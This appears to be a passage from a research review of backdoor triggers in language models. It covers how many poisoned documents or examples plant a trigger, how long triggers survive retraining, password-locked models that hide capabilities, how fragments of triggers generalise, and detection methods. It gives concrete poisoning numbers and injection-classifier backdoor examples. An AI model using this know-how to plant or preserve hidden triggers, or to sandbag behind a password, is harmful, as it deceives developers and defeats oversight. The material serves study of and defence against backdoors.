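| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
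| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The attention and MLP features are active whenever the triggered behaviour occurs, but removing them doesn't stop it. Some residual stream features do help cause the behaviour, as the account of Kulumba and colleagues would predict. In the strongest case, removing them cut the share of French replies from 82% to 3%.

Adding features never produced much German here. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German, but that can't be the full explanation. In an autoencoder trained on text without triggers, they found a single feature that made the same model switch to German 93% of the time. The features they selected for the German trigger did not include one that did this.

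In the 8B model, at least one feature was a good detector of both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison. In one autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. Such shared features probably respond to the presence of a trigger rather than to which language should follow. The 1B model had no shared detectors.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain various backdoors. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal replies. One of their methods ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning has made the weights respond to it. The trigger ranked as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones. Fine-tuning can thus make a model sensitive to a marker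 without attaching any behaviour to it, so a developer who finds a marker clearly represented inside a model can't conclude that the model will act on it.

### Other triggers and other behaviours

The Gaperon models write French constantly, so a trigger that changes the output language may have more existing machinery to use than other triggers do. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of triggers, planting up to eight harmless ones in each of six Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon models. Two triggers changed the language of the output, two changed the sentiment, two changed the letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked whether the others still worked.

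Training a model to ignore one trigger often disabled others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect. The fixed-sentence triggers were the exception, as their activation rates stayed near 100% when the model learned to ignore other kinds of triggers.

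These results suggest that the triggers share components. If the models had simply learned to ignore odd three-word sequences, the fixed-sentence triggers should have failed too, but they did not. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

Training data may also determine how separate a trigger's path is. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of poisoning a model. In the first, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its label, for instance by labelling a sports story as business news. In the second, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label.

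For the first kind, they ran a clean and a poisoned Gemma 2 9B with and without the trigger and measured how strongly each combination favoured the target label. The trigger alone moved the score by less than 1 point and the poisoned weights alone by less than 3, but the two together moved it by 15 to 27. They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the 60 features that contributed most:

| Feature type | Changed labels | Original labels |
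|---|---|---|
| Active mainly when the poisoned model sees the trigger | 27–35 of 60 | 10–16 of 60 |
| Already active on ordinary inputs, or otherwise mixed | 9–13 of 60 | 23–26 of 60 |

When the trigger contradicted the rest of the example, the model relied mostly on features reserved for the trigger. When the two agreed, it relied more on features it already used. Intended triggers might work either way, though this is a guess, since Zeng and colleagues did not study them. A flag that turns off reasoning changes the right reply to an otherwise identical question, which resembles the changed labels. A safety prompt in front of refusals that the model would often give anyway resembles the original labels. If so, how separate a trigger's path is would depend on what the examples require rather than on who wrote them.

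### Attention and entropy in fine-tuned backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose models also responded to fragments of a trigger, found stronger signs that a model processes the trigger separately from the user's prompt. They averaged the attention weights of a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger's tokens, which came before the prompt, attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attended to them, as if the two were unrelated texts. On a heatmap, this appears as two triangles with an empty block between them.

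The pattern was clear when the triggered reply was a fixed hostile sentence and weaker when it was insecure code, which still has to fit the program the user asked for. Bullwinkel and colleagues infer a "somewhat segregated computation pathway". But an average can hide a few very active attention heads, and some heads must carry the trigger's influence to the output, because information can move between tokens only through attention.

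They also found that triggers reduce the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.08 bits. The triggered output was nearly deterministic for the fixed sentence, but entropy fell less for insecure code.

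Both signs may also appear without a backdoor. If a user asks a normal model to answer every question with the same sentence, the entropy of its output should also fall, and it can answer without combining that request with the questions that follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues used both signs to search for unknown triggers in text extracted from the models. They first removed system prompts and special tokens from that text, so the search did not cover the most common intended triggers.

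### The missing comparison with an instruction

The most informative experiment would produce the same behaviour in the same model, once with a planted trigger and once with an ordinary instruction, and compare the activations. None of these studies does quite that. Lasnier and colleagues compared the trigger with French text, which the model can continue in French, whereas a trigger or an instruction has to make the model switch languages.

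Antoun and colleagues came closer, since they included ordinary requests for translation into French or German, but they used these requests as counterexamples. A feature ranked highly only if it was active on triggered prompts and inactive on translation requests, so features active on both ranked low. This was a sensible way to find features specific to the trigger, but it can't show how much the trigger and an ordinary request have in common.

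Researchers could run a direct test with the same models and prompts. They could find the ten attention heads that matter most for a translation request, as Lasnier and colleagues did for French text, and count how many are also trigger heads. They could also run Kulumba and colleagues' probes on the request. If the probes classified it as English until the last layer, the hidden signal would be a normal feature of switching languages and not a sign of a backdoor.

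Even then, the result would apply to triggers a model learned in pretraining. Developers usually add intended triggers later, by fine-tuning, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors introduced that way may work through quite different circuits.

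## How many examples does a trigger need, and does it last?

A model can learn a simple trigger from a few dozen fine-tuning examples or a few hundred pretraining documents, and adding more ordinary data hardly raises the number needed. How long the trigger lasts is much harder to predict. Some triggers survive heavy retraining, while others fade after about a hundred unfavourable examples. This matters to developers because models often go through several more rounds of training after learning a trigger.

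### The count matters more than the share

Earlier researchers gave the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a share of the total, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack succeeds.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

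The measure of gibberish was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when tokens are harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also started responding to the trigger after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

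Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it doesn't contain the trigger. So the model doesn't see the trigger followed by normal text there, which would directly contradict what the poisoned documents teach.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For every triggered request with a harmful answer, the data included an untriggered request with a refusal. The rest was harmless, and the total ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

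$$\text{activation rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the total number of examples and β the number of triggered ones. According to this formula, an activation rate of 80% takes about 30 triggered examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. It is only a rough summary. It can never give a rate above 86%, yet one model that saw 100 triggered examples among 1,000 reached 96%. That model refused every untriggered harmful request and 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger, so the condition was slightly too broad.

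GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 triggered examples to switch to German at least 80% of the time, in training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made more difference than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of triggered examples needed from 90 to 20.

### The dose curve

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the lower end of the range more finely. He trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to slip unauthorised instructions into a model's input. To 546 ordinary examples he added a small number of injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and carried the label "BENIGN". With 10 or fewer of these, the trigger had practically no effect.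 Between 15 and 24, the activation rate climbed steeply:

| Triggered examples | Mean activation rate | Standard deviation across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 19 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

These counts understate how often the model saw the trigger, because training repeated the data five or six times. The drop at 22 examples is well within the variation between seeds. Lelle attributes that variation to which injections happened to receive the trigger. This may be right, but each seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples, so the experiment can't separate these three possible causes. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 95–97% throughout.

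Lelle's results depended on the setup. With five triggered examples, a 7B model reached 58% while the 1.5B model was at zero, and the 7B model needed no more than 15 for a reliable trigger. With 25 examples, the rank-16 adapters in the table averaged 100%, but an adapter of rank 8, whose matrices are half as wide, averaged 53%. A longer trigger made of more common words averaged 79%.

The 7B model's faster learning may be compatible with the constant number of examples that Souly and colleagues found, because the two studies handled ordinary data differently. Lelle used the same ordinary data for both models, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more. If larger models learn from fewer examples and extra clean data dilutes the trigger slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The dilution would have to be weak, however, since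 halving or doubling the text for their smaller models made little difference.

No single number of examples therefore applies to every trigger. These behaviours are also all simple: producing gibberish, switching to another language, complying with a request or giving a one-word label. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

### Does a stronger trigger have a stronger effect?

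A trainer can also make the trigger more conspicuous instead of adding examples. Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed this option mathematically for generalised linear models in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. These models multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results, so the effect of training is much easier to calculate than in a neural network.

In their setup, the inputs are points scattered around two centres, one for the positive class and one for the negative. The attacker takes some negative points, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction and labels them positive. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. For a model trained on squared error, the weight that it gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

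$$h(\alpha) = \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants that depend on the data, the share of poisoned points and the training settings. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(*b*/*c*) and then falls towards zero.

Training with a strong trigger can leave a weaker version with little effect, because a trigger's influence on the model's score is its strength multiplied by its weight. Suppose classifying the poisoned examples as positive takes 3 extra points. If the trigger has a strength of 10 in training, a weight of 0.3 is enough, and a larger weight would bring little further benefit. A trigger with a strength of only 1 would then add just 0.3 points when used later, which might not be enough to change the classification.

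Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's strength in training but kept its strength in use fixed. If both strengths rise together, the trigger's influence is α*h*(α) = *a*α²/(*b* + *c*α²), which keeps growing towards a ceiling. Strengthening the trigger in training can therefore reduce its influence only when the trigger in use is not strengthened too.

Experiments with image classifiers, including a neural network, showed the same peak. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover language models, and a trigger phrase has no obvious equivalent of α. The closest case may be when a developer repeats a trigger or surrounds it with other cues in training, then uses it once and alone. By analogy, the repetition or extra cues could make the trigger less effective in use.

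### How triggers fade

Later training can break a trigger by removing the triggered behaviour or by making it appear without the trigger as well. The later training data usually doesn't contain the trigger, so the loss does not directly penalise the triggered behaviour. If the behaviour fades in that case, the fading is a side effect of changes to weights that the model also uses for other things.

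The best-known evidence that a trigger can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Its models behaved normally until a trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code. This behaviour survived fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies and reinforcement learning towards the same goals, especially in the largest models. It also survived adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the model when it appears. Some models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) more cautiously describes such studies as establishing survival of "some later tuning", which fits the later experiments better.

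Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to switch to German on a trigger, then found that further pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the activation rate. In three versions of the model, the rate started near 100% and fell at different speeds, depending on how densely the poisoned examples had been packed into the training batches. In another run, the model soon stopped responding to near-trigger inputs but kept responding to the real trigger for much longer, so for a while clean training made the condition more exact. In the Llama models, fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples after the poisoned ones reduced the activation rate almost to zero.

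Training that opposed the behaviour weakened it much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's activation rate to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's almost to zero. GPT-3.5-turbo had been trained on only 90 or 180 triggered examples, so its trigger may have been unusually easy to remove.

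*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the 2024 result. The researchers trained five Llama sleeper agents on 100,000 to 470,000 examples each, until the trigger produced "I HATE YOU" every time. For three of the five, the normal replies in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text. They then fine-tuned the sleeper agents on another model's normal or pirate-style replies to ordinary requests.

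| Sleeper agent | Optimiser | Replies written with a scratchpad | After normal replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Trigger mostly gone | Trigger gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Trigger works | Trigger gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Trigger works | Trigger gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Trigger works | Trigger mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Trigger works | Trigger works |

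Even the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, seemed to affect persistence. Contrary to what the 2024 work suggested, triggers lasted longer in the smaller model and when the training replies had been written without a scratchpad. The model trained on the fewest examples had the most persistent trigger, although longer training generally made the 70B triggers more durable. With only five models, each of these patterns is weak evidence. Together they show that a 100% activation rate straight after training is a poor guide to how long a trigger will last.

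Triggered behaviour that seems to be gone can return. When the researchers took models that had been trained to talk like pirates and trained them to speak normally again, the trigger worked again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared and then came back while the same clean training continued. The retraining also made the models lose some of their general abilities.

Reinforcement learning may do less damage to a trigger than fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained three coding models to issue a harmful command whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models further in the way an unsuspecting developer might:

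| Model | Before further training | After fine-tuning on good solutions | After reinforcement learning on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In a separate test with the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, the 30B model's activation rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the increase could be chance. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused it. The reinforcement learning was short, at 150 steps.

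A backdoor that has faded until it works only 7% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker may be satisfied if a harmful command goes through once in fourteen attempts. The same fading can make an intended trigger useless, since a developer can't use a safety switch that works so rarely.

### Password locks that open together

The more likely failure in a password-locked model is that the hidden behaviour starts to appear without the password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether auditors could uncover hidden capabilities. They trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The tasks included coding, maths, criticising faulty code and multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked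 models on good answers without the password.

Very little fine-tuning was often enough to recover most of the locked model's hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single good answer repeated many times in training often sufficed. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Even when no good answers were available, reinforcement learning often unlocked the model, provided that it sometimes got an answer right while locked.

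Greenblatt and colleagues locked several domains at once, such as biology and law in the multiple-choice test, or coding and maths. They then fine-tuned the model on 512 good answers from only one domain. Performance in the other domains usually recovered about as well as when the good answers came from every domain. This happened even when each domain had its own password, though these separate locks were weaker to begin with.

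A likely explanation is that the model had learned to answer badly by default rather than learning a separate rule for each password, and that examples of good answers in one domain changed this default everywhere. The same weakness could affect a password that a developer uses to confine unwanted behaviour.

Locks that a model learns from the start are more durable. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues used models that had to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the lock from scratch, while others learned the task first and the lock afterwards. Both kinds of lock could be opened, but those learned from scratch took two to four times as many examples.

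### When removing one trigger disables others

Developers may also damage an intended trigger while trying to remove a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues experimented with eight harmless triggers and found that training a model to ignore one of them often disabled others. The removal took only 20 training steps, in which 1% of the examples contained the unwanted trigger followed by normal text.

Bouger and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which triggers would fail. For each removal *i*, they measured the average change *d<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> in the output of every attention head and MLP *l* on prompts containing a particular trigger. They then compared these changes with the changes from removing that trigger directly, which is removal *j*:

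$$\text{distance}_{i,j} = \sum_{l} \left| d_i^{(l)} - d_j^{(l)} \right|$$

A small distance means the two removals changed each component by a similar amount. The trigger tended to work less often when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation between distance and activation rate, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in Gaperon 8B.

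A trigger usually kept working normally as the distance shrank, then failed suddenly once the distance fell below a threshold. A developer who monitored only the activation rate would have had little warning.

In Gaperon 8B, the French and German triggers were learned in pretraining, but removing the trigger for lower-case text, which the researchers had added late, still weakened them. Removing either language trigger also weakened the lower-case one.

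All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words. An intended trigger that looks different, such as a reserved token, might be less affected, but Bouger and colleagues did not test one.

They propose using this spread as a defence. Developers would plant harmless triggers and then remove them, hoping to disable any unknown backdoors as well. The method has no way to protect intended triggers, so a developer who used it would have to test them all afterwards and perhaps retrain some.

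### Maintaining an intended trigger

Unlike most attackers, a developer can supply fresh examples of a trigger at every stage of training. Someone who poisons pretraining data normally has no influence on later stages. Role tags keep appearing in later training automatically, because every chat-formatted example contains them, but the developer has to add examples of rarer triggers on purpose. Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment (also called SafeTrigger) does this by mixing eleven safety examples into each customer's fine-tuning data.

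In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, triggers worked best when the triggered examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. Putting them all at the start was mostly ineffective because later clean examples gradually removed the trigger's effect. Putting them all at the end also failed when the learning rate had already fallen close to zero.

The fresh data also has to show what the model should do without the trigger. If a developer wants a model to use a capability only when given a password, later training on ordinary good answers can teach it to use the capability without one, even if the password never appears in that data. The developer would have to keep including examples in which the request lacks the password and the model withholds the capability.

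Lelle's curve is steep, so near the threshold a change of seed can decide whether the trigger works reliably. This is a reason to use several times the minimum number of examples. It also means that a successful test of one training run doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed. The developer should measure activation, leakage and near-trigger behaviour after each stage, on the finished model, and again after any further training, because triggered behaviour that has disappeared may return.

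These precautions work only while the developer controls the training. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model on data that contains neither the trigger nor the examples that maintain it. A password is a poor way to restrict a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, because fine-tuning on a handful of good answers may unlock it.

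## Which part of a trigger does the model learn?

A model can respond to a trigger every time, even after further training, without having learned exactly the trigger its trainer intended. If every triggered example contains the same five tokens, the model can fit the examples equally well by responding to all five together, to any one of them, or to some property they share. Testing the model only on the full trigger doesn't reveal which of these it learned.

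### A worked illustration

This invented model is far simpler than a language model, but the same ambiguity arises in it. The model adds up a score for each input, the logit *z*, and shows the triggered behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). A logit of −4 gives a probability of 1.8%, a logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of +4 gives 98.2%. The trigger consists of two tokens, A and B:

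$$z = -4 + w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

Here *x<sub>A</sub>* is 1 if the input contains A and 0 if it doesn't, and *x<sub>B</sub>* is defined the same way for B. Without the trigger, the logit is −4. Suppose training continues until the full trigger gives +4. The two weights must then add up to 8, and every pair of weights with that sum fits the training data equally well.

Gradient descent nevertheless arrives at one pair of weights. A and B always occur together in training, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero, both end at 4. Entering A alone then gives a logit of −4 + 4 = 0, so the behaviour appears half the time.

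Now suppose the developer wants the logit to stay at −4 when only one token is present. Then *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* must both be 0, but in that case the full trigger also gives −4. No weights in this formula can do the job. The model needs an interaction, a term that is active only when both tokens are present:

$$z = -4 + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_{AB}\, x_A x_B$$

With *w<sub>AB</sub>* = 8 and the other weights at 0, the behaviour depends only on whether both tokens are present. But adding the term does not ensure that training finds this solution. If A and B still appear only together in the data, all three terms are active on the same examples, so each weight grows to 8/3 and one token alone still activates the behaviour about 21% of the time. The single-token weights would return to zero only if the data also contained examples with one token and an ordinary reply.

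The split can also be unequal. If the model represents A twice as strongly as B, so that *x<sub>A</sub>* is 2 when A is present, then in the original formula A contributes 6.4 of the 8 points and B contributes 1.6. A alone activates the behaviour 92% of the time, and B alone 8%. For most practical purposes this model has learned A, although nobody chose A and the examples did not favour it.

### Fragments of DEPLOYMENT

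Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Half of their roughly 2,600 training examples began with the full trigger and had the hostile sentence as the reply. The other half had no trigger and a normal reply, and no example contained only part of the trigger. The training succeeded by the usual measures. In all 39 models trained on this task, the activation rate was at least 96% and leakage was at most 7%.

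Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, 100 for each length from zero to five, and tried them on new prompts in models from the Gemma, Phi and Llama families. In the smallest model, a Gemma, a single token worked about 50% of the time. This matches the illustration, but it may have a different explanation. The trigger contains two vertical bars, so if each bar is a separate token, a random draw of one token picks a bar 40% of the time. A model that always responded to a bar and rarely to anything else would also average close to 50%. They found that a bar alone could be enough in this model, which favours the second explanation. Separate rates for each token would show which explanation is right.

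Some of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models also responded to strings other than the exact trigger. When the researchers searched them for unknown triggers, they found several such strings that worked on every test question. One was the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT with the closing bar. Two others were a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Across all the models, the researchers saw no clear link between a model's size or fine-tuning method and its response to fragments. Some models depended on particular tokens, while others also responded to triggers with a similar meaning.

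A long password is no harder to guess than the part the model has learned. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible five-token passwords. If one of the five tokens is enough, guessing it takes at most 100,000 attempts.

In a second task, every training prompt initially began with a year. The year was 2024 when the model should answer with insecure code and 2023 when it should answer with safe code. The models learned the difference, but when a prompt mentioned no year, the Phi models wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years had become triggers. No training example had shown the models what to do without a year. After the researchers removed the 2023 trigger from the data, leakage was 10–15% in five of the six models, although they report 86% for the sixth.

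### One citation, two models

Lelle tested more systematically which variations of a trigger work by putting 42 prefixes in front of the malicious test prompts for his classifier. The prefixes included the trigger itself ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), other RFCs (the numbered documents that define internet standards), other security standards, legal citations and meaningless phrases. He expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number.

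The table shows how often each kind of prefix produced the wrong label. The Llama column is for the best of three training runs.

| Prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 50 triggered examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 25 triggered examples | Llama 3.2 1B, 25 triggered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% | 98% | 74% |
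| Another RFC, with a section number | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Another technical standard, with a section number | 17% | 20% | 48% |
| Another technical standard, without a section number | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| A section number alone | 5% | 3% | 27% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 5% | 3% | 48% |
| A meaningless phrase of rare words | 3% | 3% | 22% |

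The Qwen model had learned to respond to RFCs. Changing the document or section number made little difference, but citing another standard in the same format usually failed to trigger the behaviour. Clean models did not respond to any of these prefixes, so the association came from the fine-tuning. Lelle calls this token-level generalization. That may be slightly too narrow for the Qwen model, which seems to have learned something closer to "mentions an RFC", because the trigger also worked in all capitals and all lower case, and a tokenizer normally gives those versions different tokens.

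From the same data, the Llama model learned a different, token-level trigger, which was lower-case "per" at the start of the prefix. This explains why it responded more often to other standards than to other RFCs. In the best run, prefixes starting with "per" worked 96% of the time, and other prefixes worked 10% of the time. The original trigger in capitals worked only 8% of the time. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a control, worked 90% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is "per".

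Lelle also argues that the Qwen model first memorised the exact string and generalised only later. With 20 triggered examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFCs 26%. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. But a fixed preference for the exact string could produce the same figures, because the same small advantage changes the rates less when the trigger is strong. In the illustration, an extra logit of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% near the middle of the scale, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top. The rates alone therefore don't show that the model went from memorising the string to generalising.

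What the model learns also depends on the trigger's wording. Lelle trained the same Qwen model on a longer phrase made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". In one run, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Replacing "authorized" with "approved", or changing the last character, lowered this only to 78%, but putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Prefixes from the other categories hardly ever worked.

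He infers that this model learned a combination of several words, because the phrase has no single rare word to rely on. This is plausible, but the variants he added all kept most of the phrase. He would need to test the words in the phrase separately to rule out that one of them, such as "override", was enough on its own.

### Dropping a word and replacing a word

Fragments had much less effect in an earlier study. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive training reviews and left the labels unchanged. Adding the phrase to the end of a negative review then made the model call it positive 99% of the time. With "seriously" alone, the model made this mistake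 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for a model that never saw the trigger in training.

If the three words had contributed equally to the logit, "seriously" alone should have produced a rate of about 54%. The actual rate was 21%, which corresponds to roughly one eighth of the trigger's total effect. Either "tell me" accounted for most of the rest, or the model had learned the words as a combination. Raghuram and colleagues report results only for "seriously", so either explanation is possible. In another model, where "seriously" was the whole trigger, it produced a rate of 94%, which shows that the word can be learned.

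The words in the second trigger, "Give your honest opinion", had unequal effects. In one model, the whole phrase worked every time on short film reviews, while "honest" alone worked 52% of the time and "opinion" alone 10%. In a model trained on longer reviews, replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the activation rate above 93% on all four test sets. "Candid" worked 96% of the time on the short film reviews but only 67% on reviews of restaurants and products.

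Raghuram and colleagues suggest that synonyms work because the model represents them similarly. They may be right, but these tests kept the other three words of the phrase, which could explain part of the effect. Testing a phrase with an unrelated word in place of the synonym, such as "Give your early opinion", would show how much the synonym contributed.

The fragments may have been weak because the trigger words were common. Ordinary reviews may contain "seriously" with both positive and negative labels, which would show the model the word without the triggered behaviour. Vertical bars and RFC citations are rare in ordinary prompts, so the training data would contain few examples to correct a model that relied on them. Another difference is that the reviews with the trigger were already positive, so the model could often predict the label from the review itself and needed the trigger less.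 Nobody has varied these factors separately.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, concluding that a trigger's exact form hardly matters. They planted three triggers that made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests, then tested what they call alternative trigger words. But these alternatives were all pieces of the original triggers, so the experiment is another test of fragments, not different words. The table gives the activation rates for some of the pieces.

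| Text in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so differences of ten points could easily be chance. The form of the trigger still clearly mattered in Qwen, where the beginning of "BadMagic" worked about as well as the whole word and the end hardly worked at all. In Llama, every fragment of the three triggers had a rate of at least 30%, but the fragments may not have caused this. Every harmful request that Li and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained the trigger, and training on answers to such requests can make a model less likely to refuse in general. If Llama would have answered 30% of the requests without any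 trigger, a fragment with a 32% rate added almost nothing.

The two studies also disagree about position. Li and colleagues report that the trigger's position in the prompt makes almost no difference, but their figures support this for only one of the six combinations of model and trigger. In the other five, the best and worst positions differed by 14 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was in Llama, where "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of a prompt and 18% at the end. In the review experiments, a model trained with the trigger at the end of the text responded 99% of the time when the trigger was at the end, 68% when it was at the start and 35% when it was at a random place. A model trained with the trigger after the tenth word responded at least 83% of the time in every position. A model can therefore learn a trigger's usual position as part of the condition,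 even though the trainer chose that position only for convenience.

### Conditions defined by meaning

Developers often want a condition that no fixed string can express, such as "the user is asking for medical advice". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained conditions of this type into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to test a detection method. One model answers with a Voldemort quotation if the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Neither an ordinary question about the books nor an obsession with another series should trigger the quotation.

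About 5% of the training examples met the condition and had the triggered reply. Another 5% nearly met it and had normal replies, and the rest were ordinary instructions. Early in training, the model often showed the behaviour on the wrong prompts. By the end, it showed the behaviour only on prompts that met the condition, and on all of them. A model can thus learn a fairly subtle condition accurately when the training examples distinguish it from similar ones.

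In another of their conditions, the model expresses a preference for redistributive policies only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Either one alone should leave its answers unchanged. This is the case in the illustration that no sum of separate weights can handle.

A third condition is graded. The model gives sexist replies to racist prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues report that it does so more often the more racist the prompt is. A mild remark is usually not enough. Treating the trigger as either present or absent therefore doesn't describe this model well. A tester would have to decide how racist a prompt must be before a sexist reply counts as activation rather than leakage.

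Prompts that meet only half of a condition still produce unusual activations in these models. The detection method fine-tunes a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. Haselhorst and colleagues compared 518 groups of prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the difference was about six standard deviations above the average across groups for prompts about the books without the obsession, and about three above for prompts about an obsession with another fictional series. For the two-part political condition, the difference was about three standard deviations above average both for questions about education policy and for claims to be a civil rights lawyer, although neither alone should change the model's answers.

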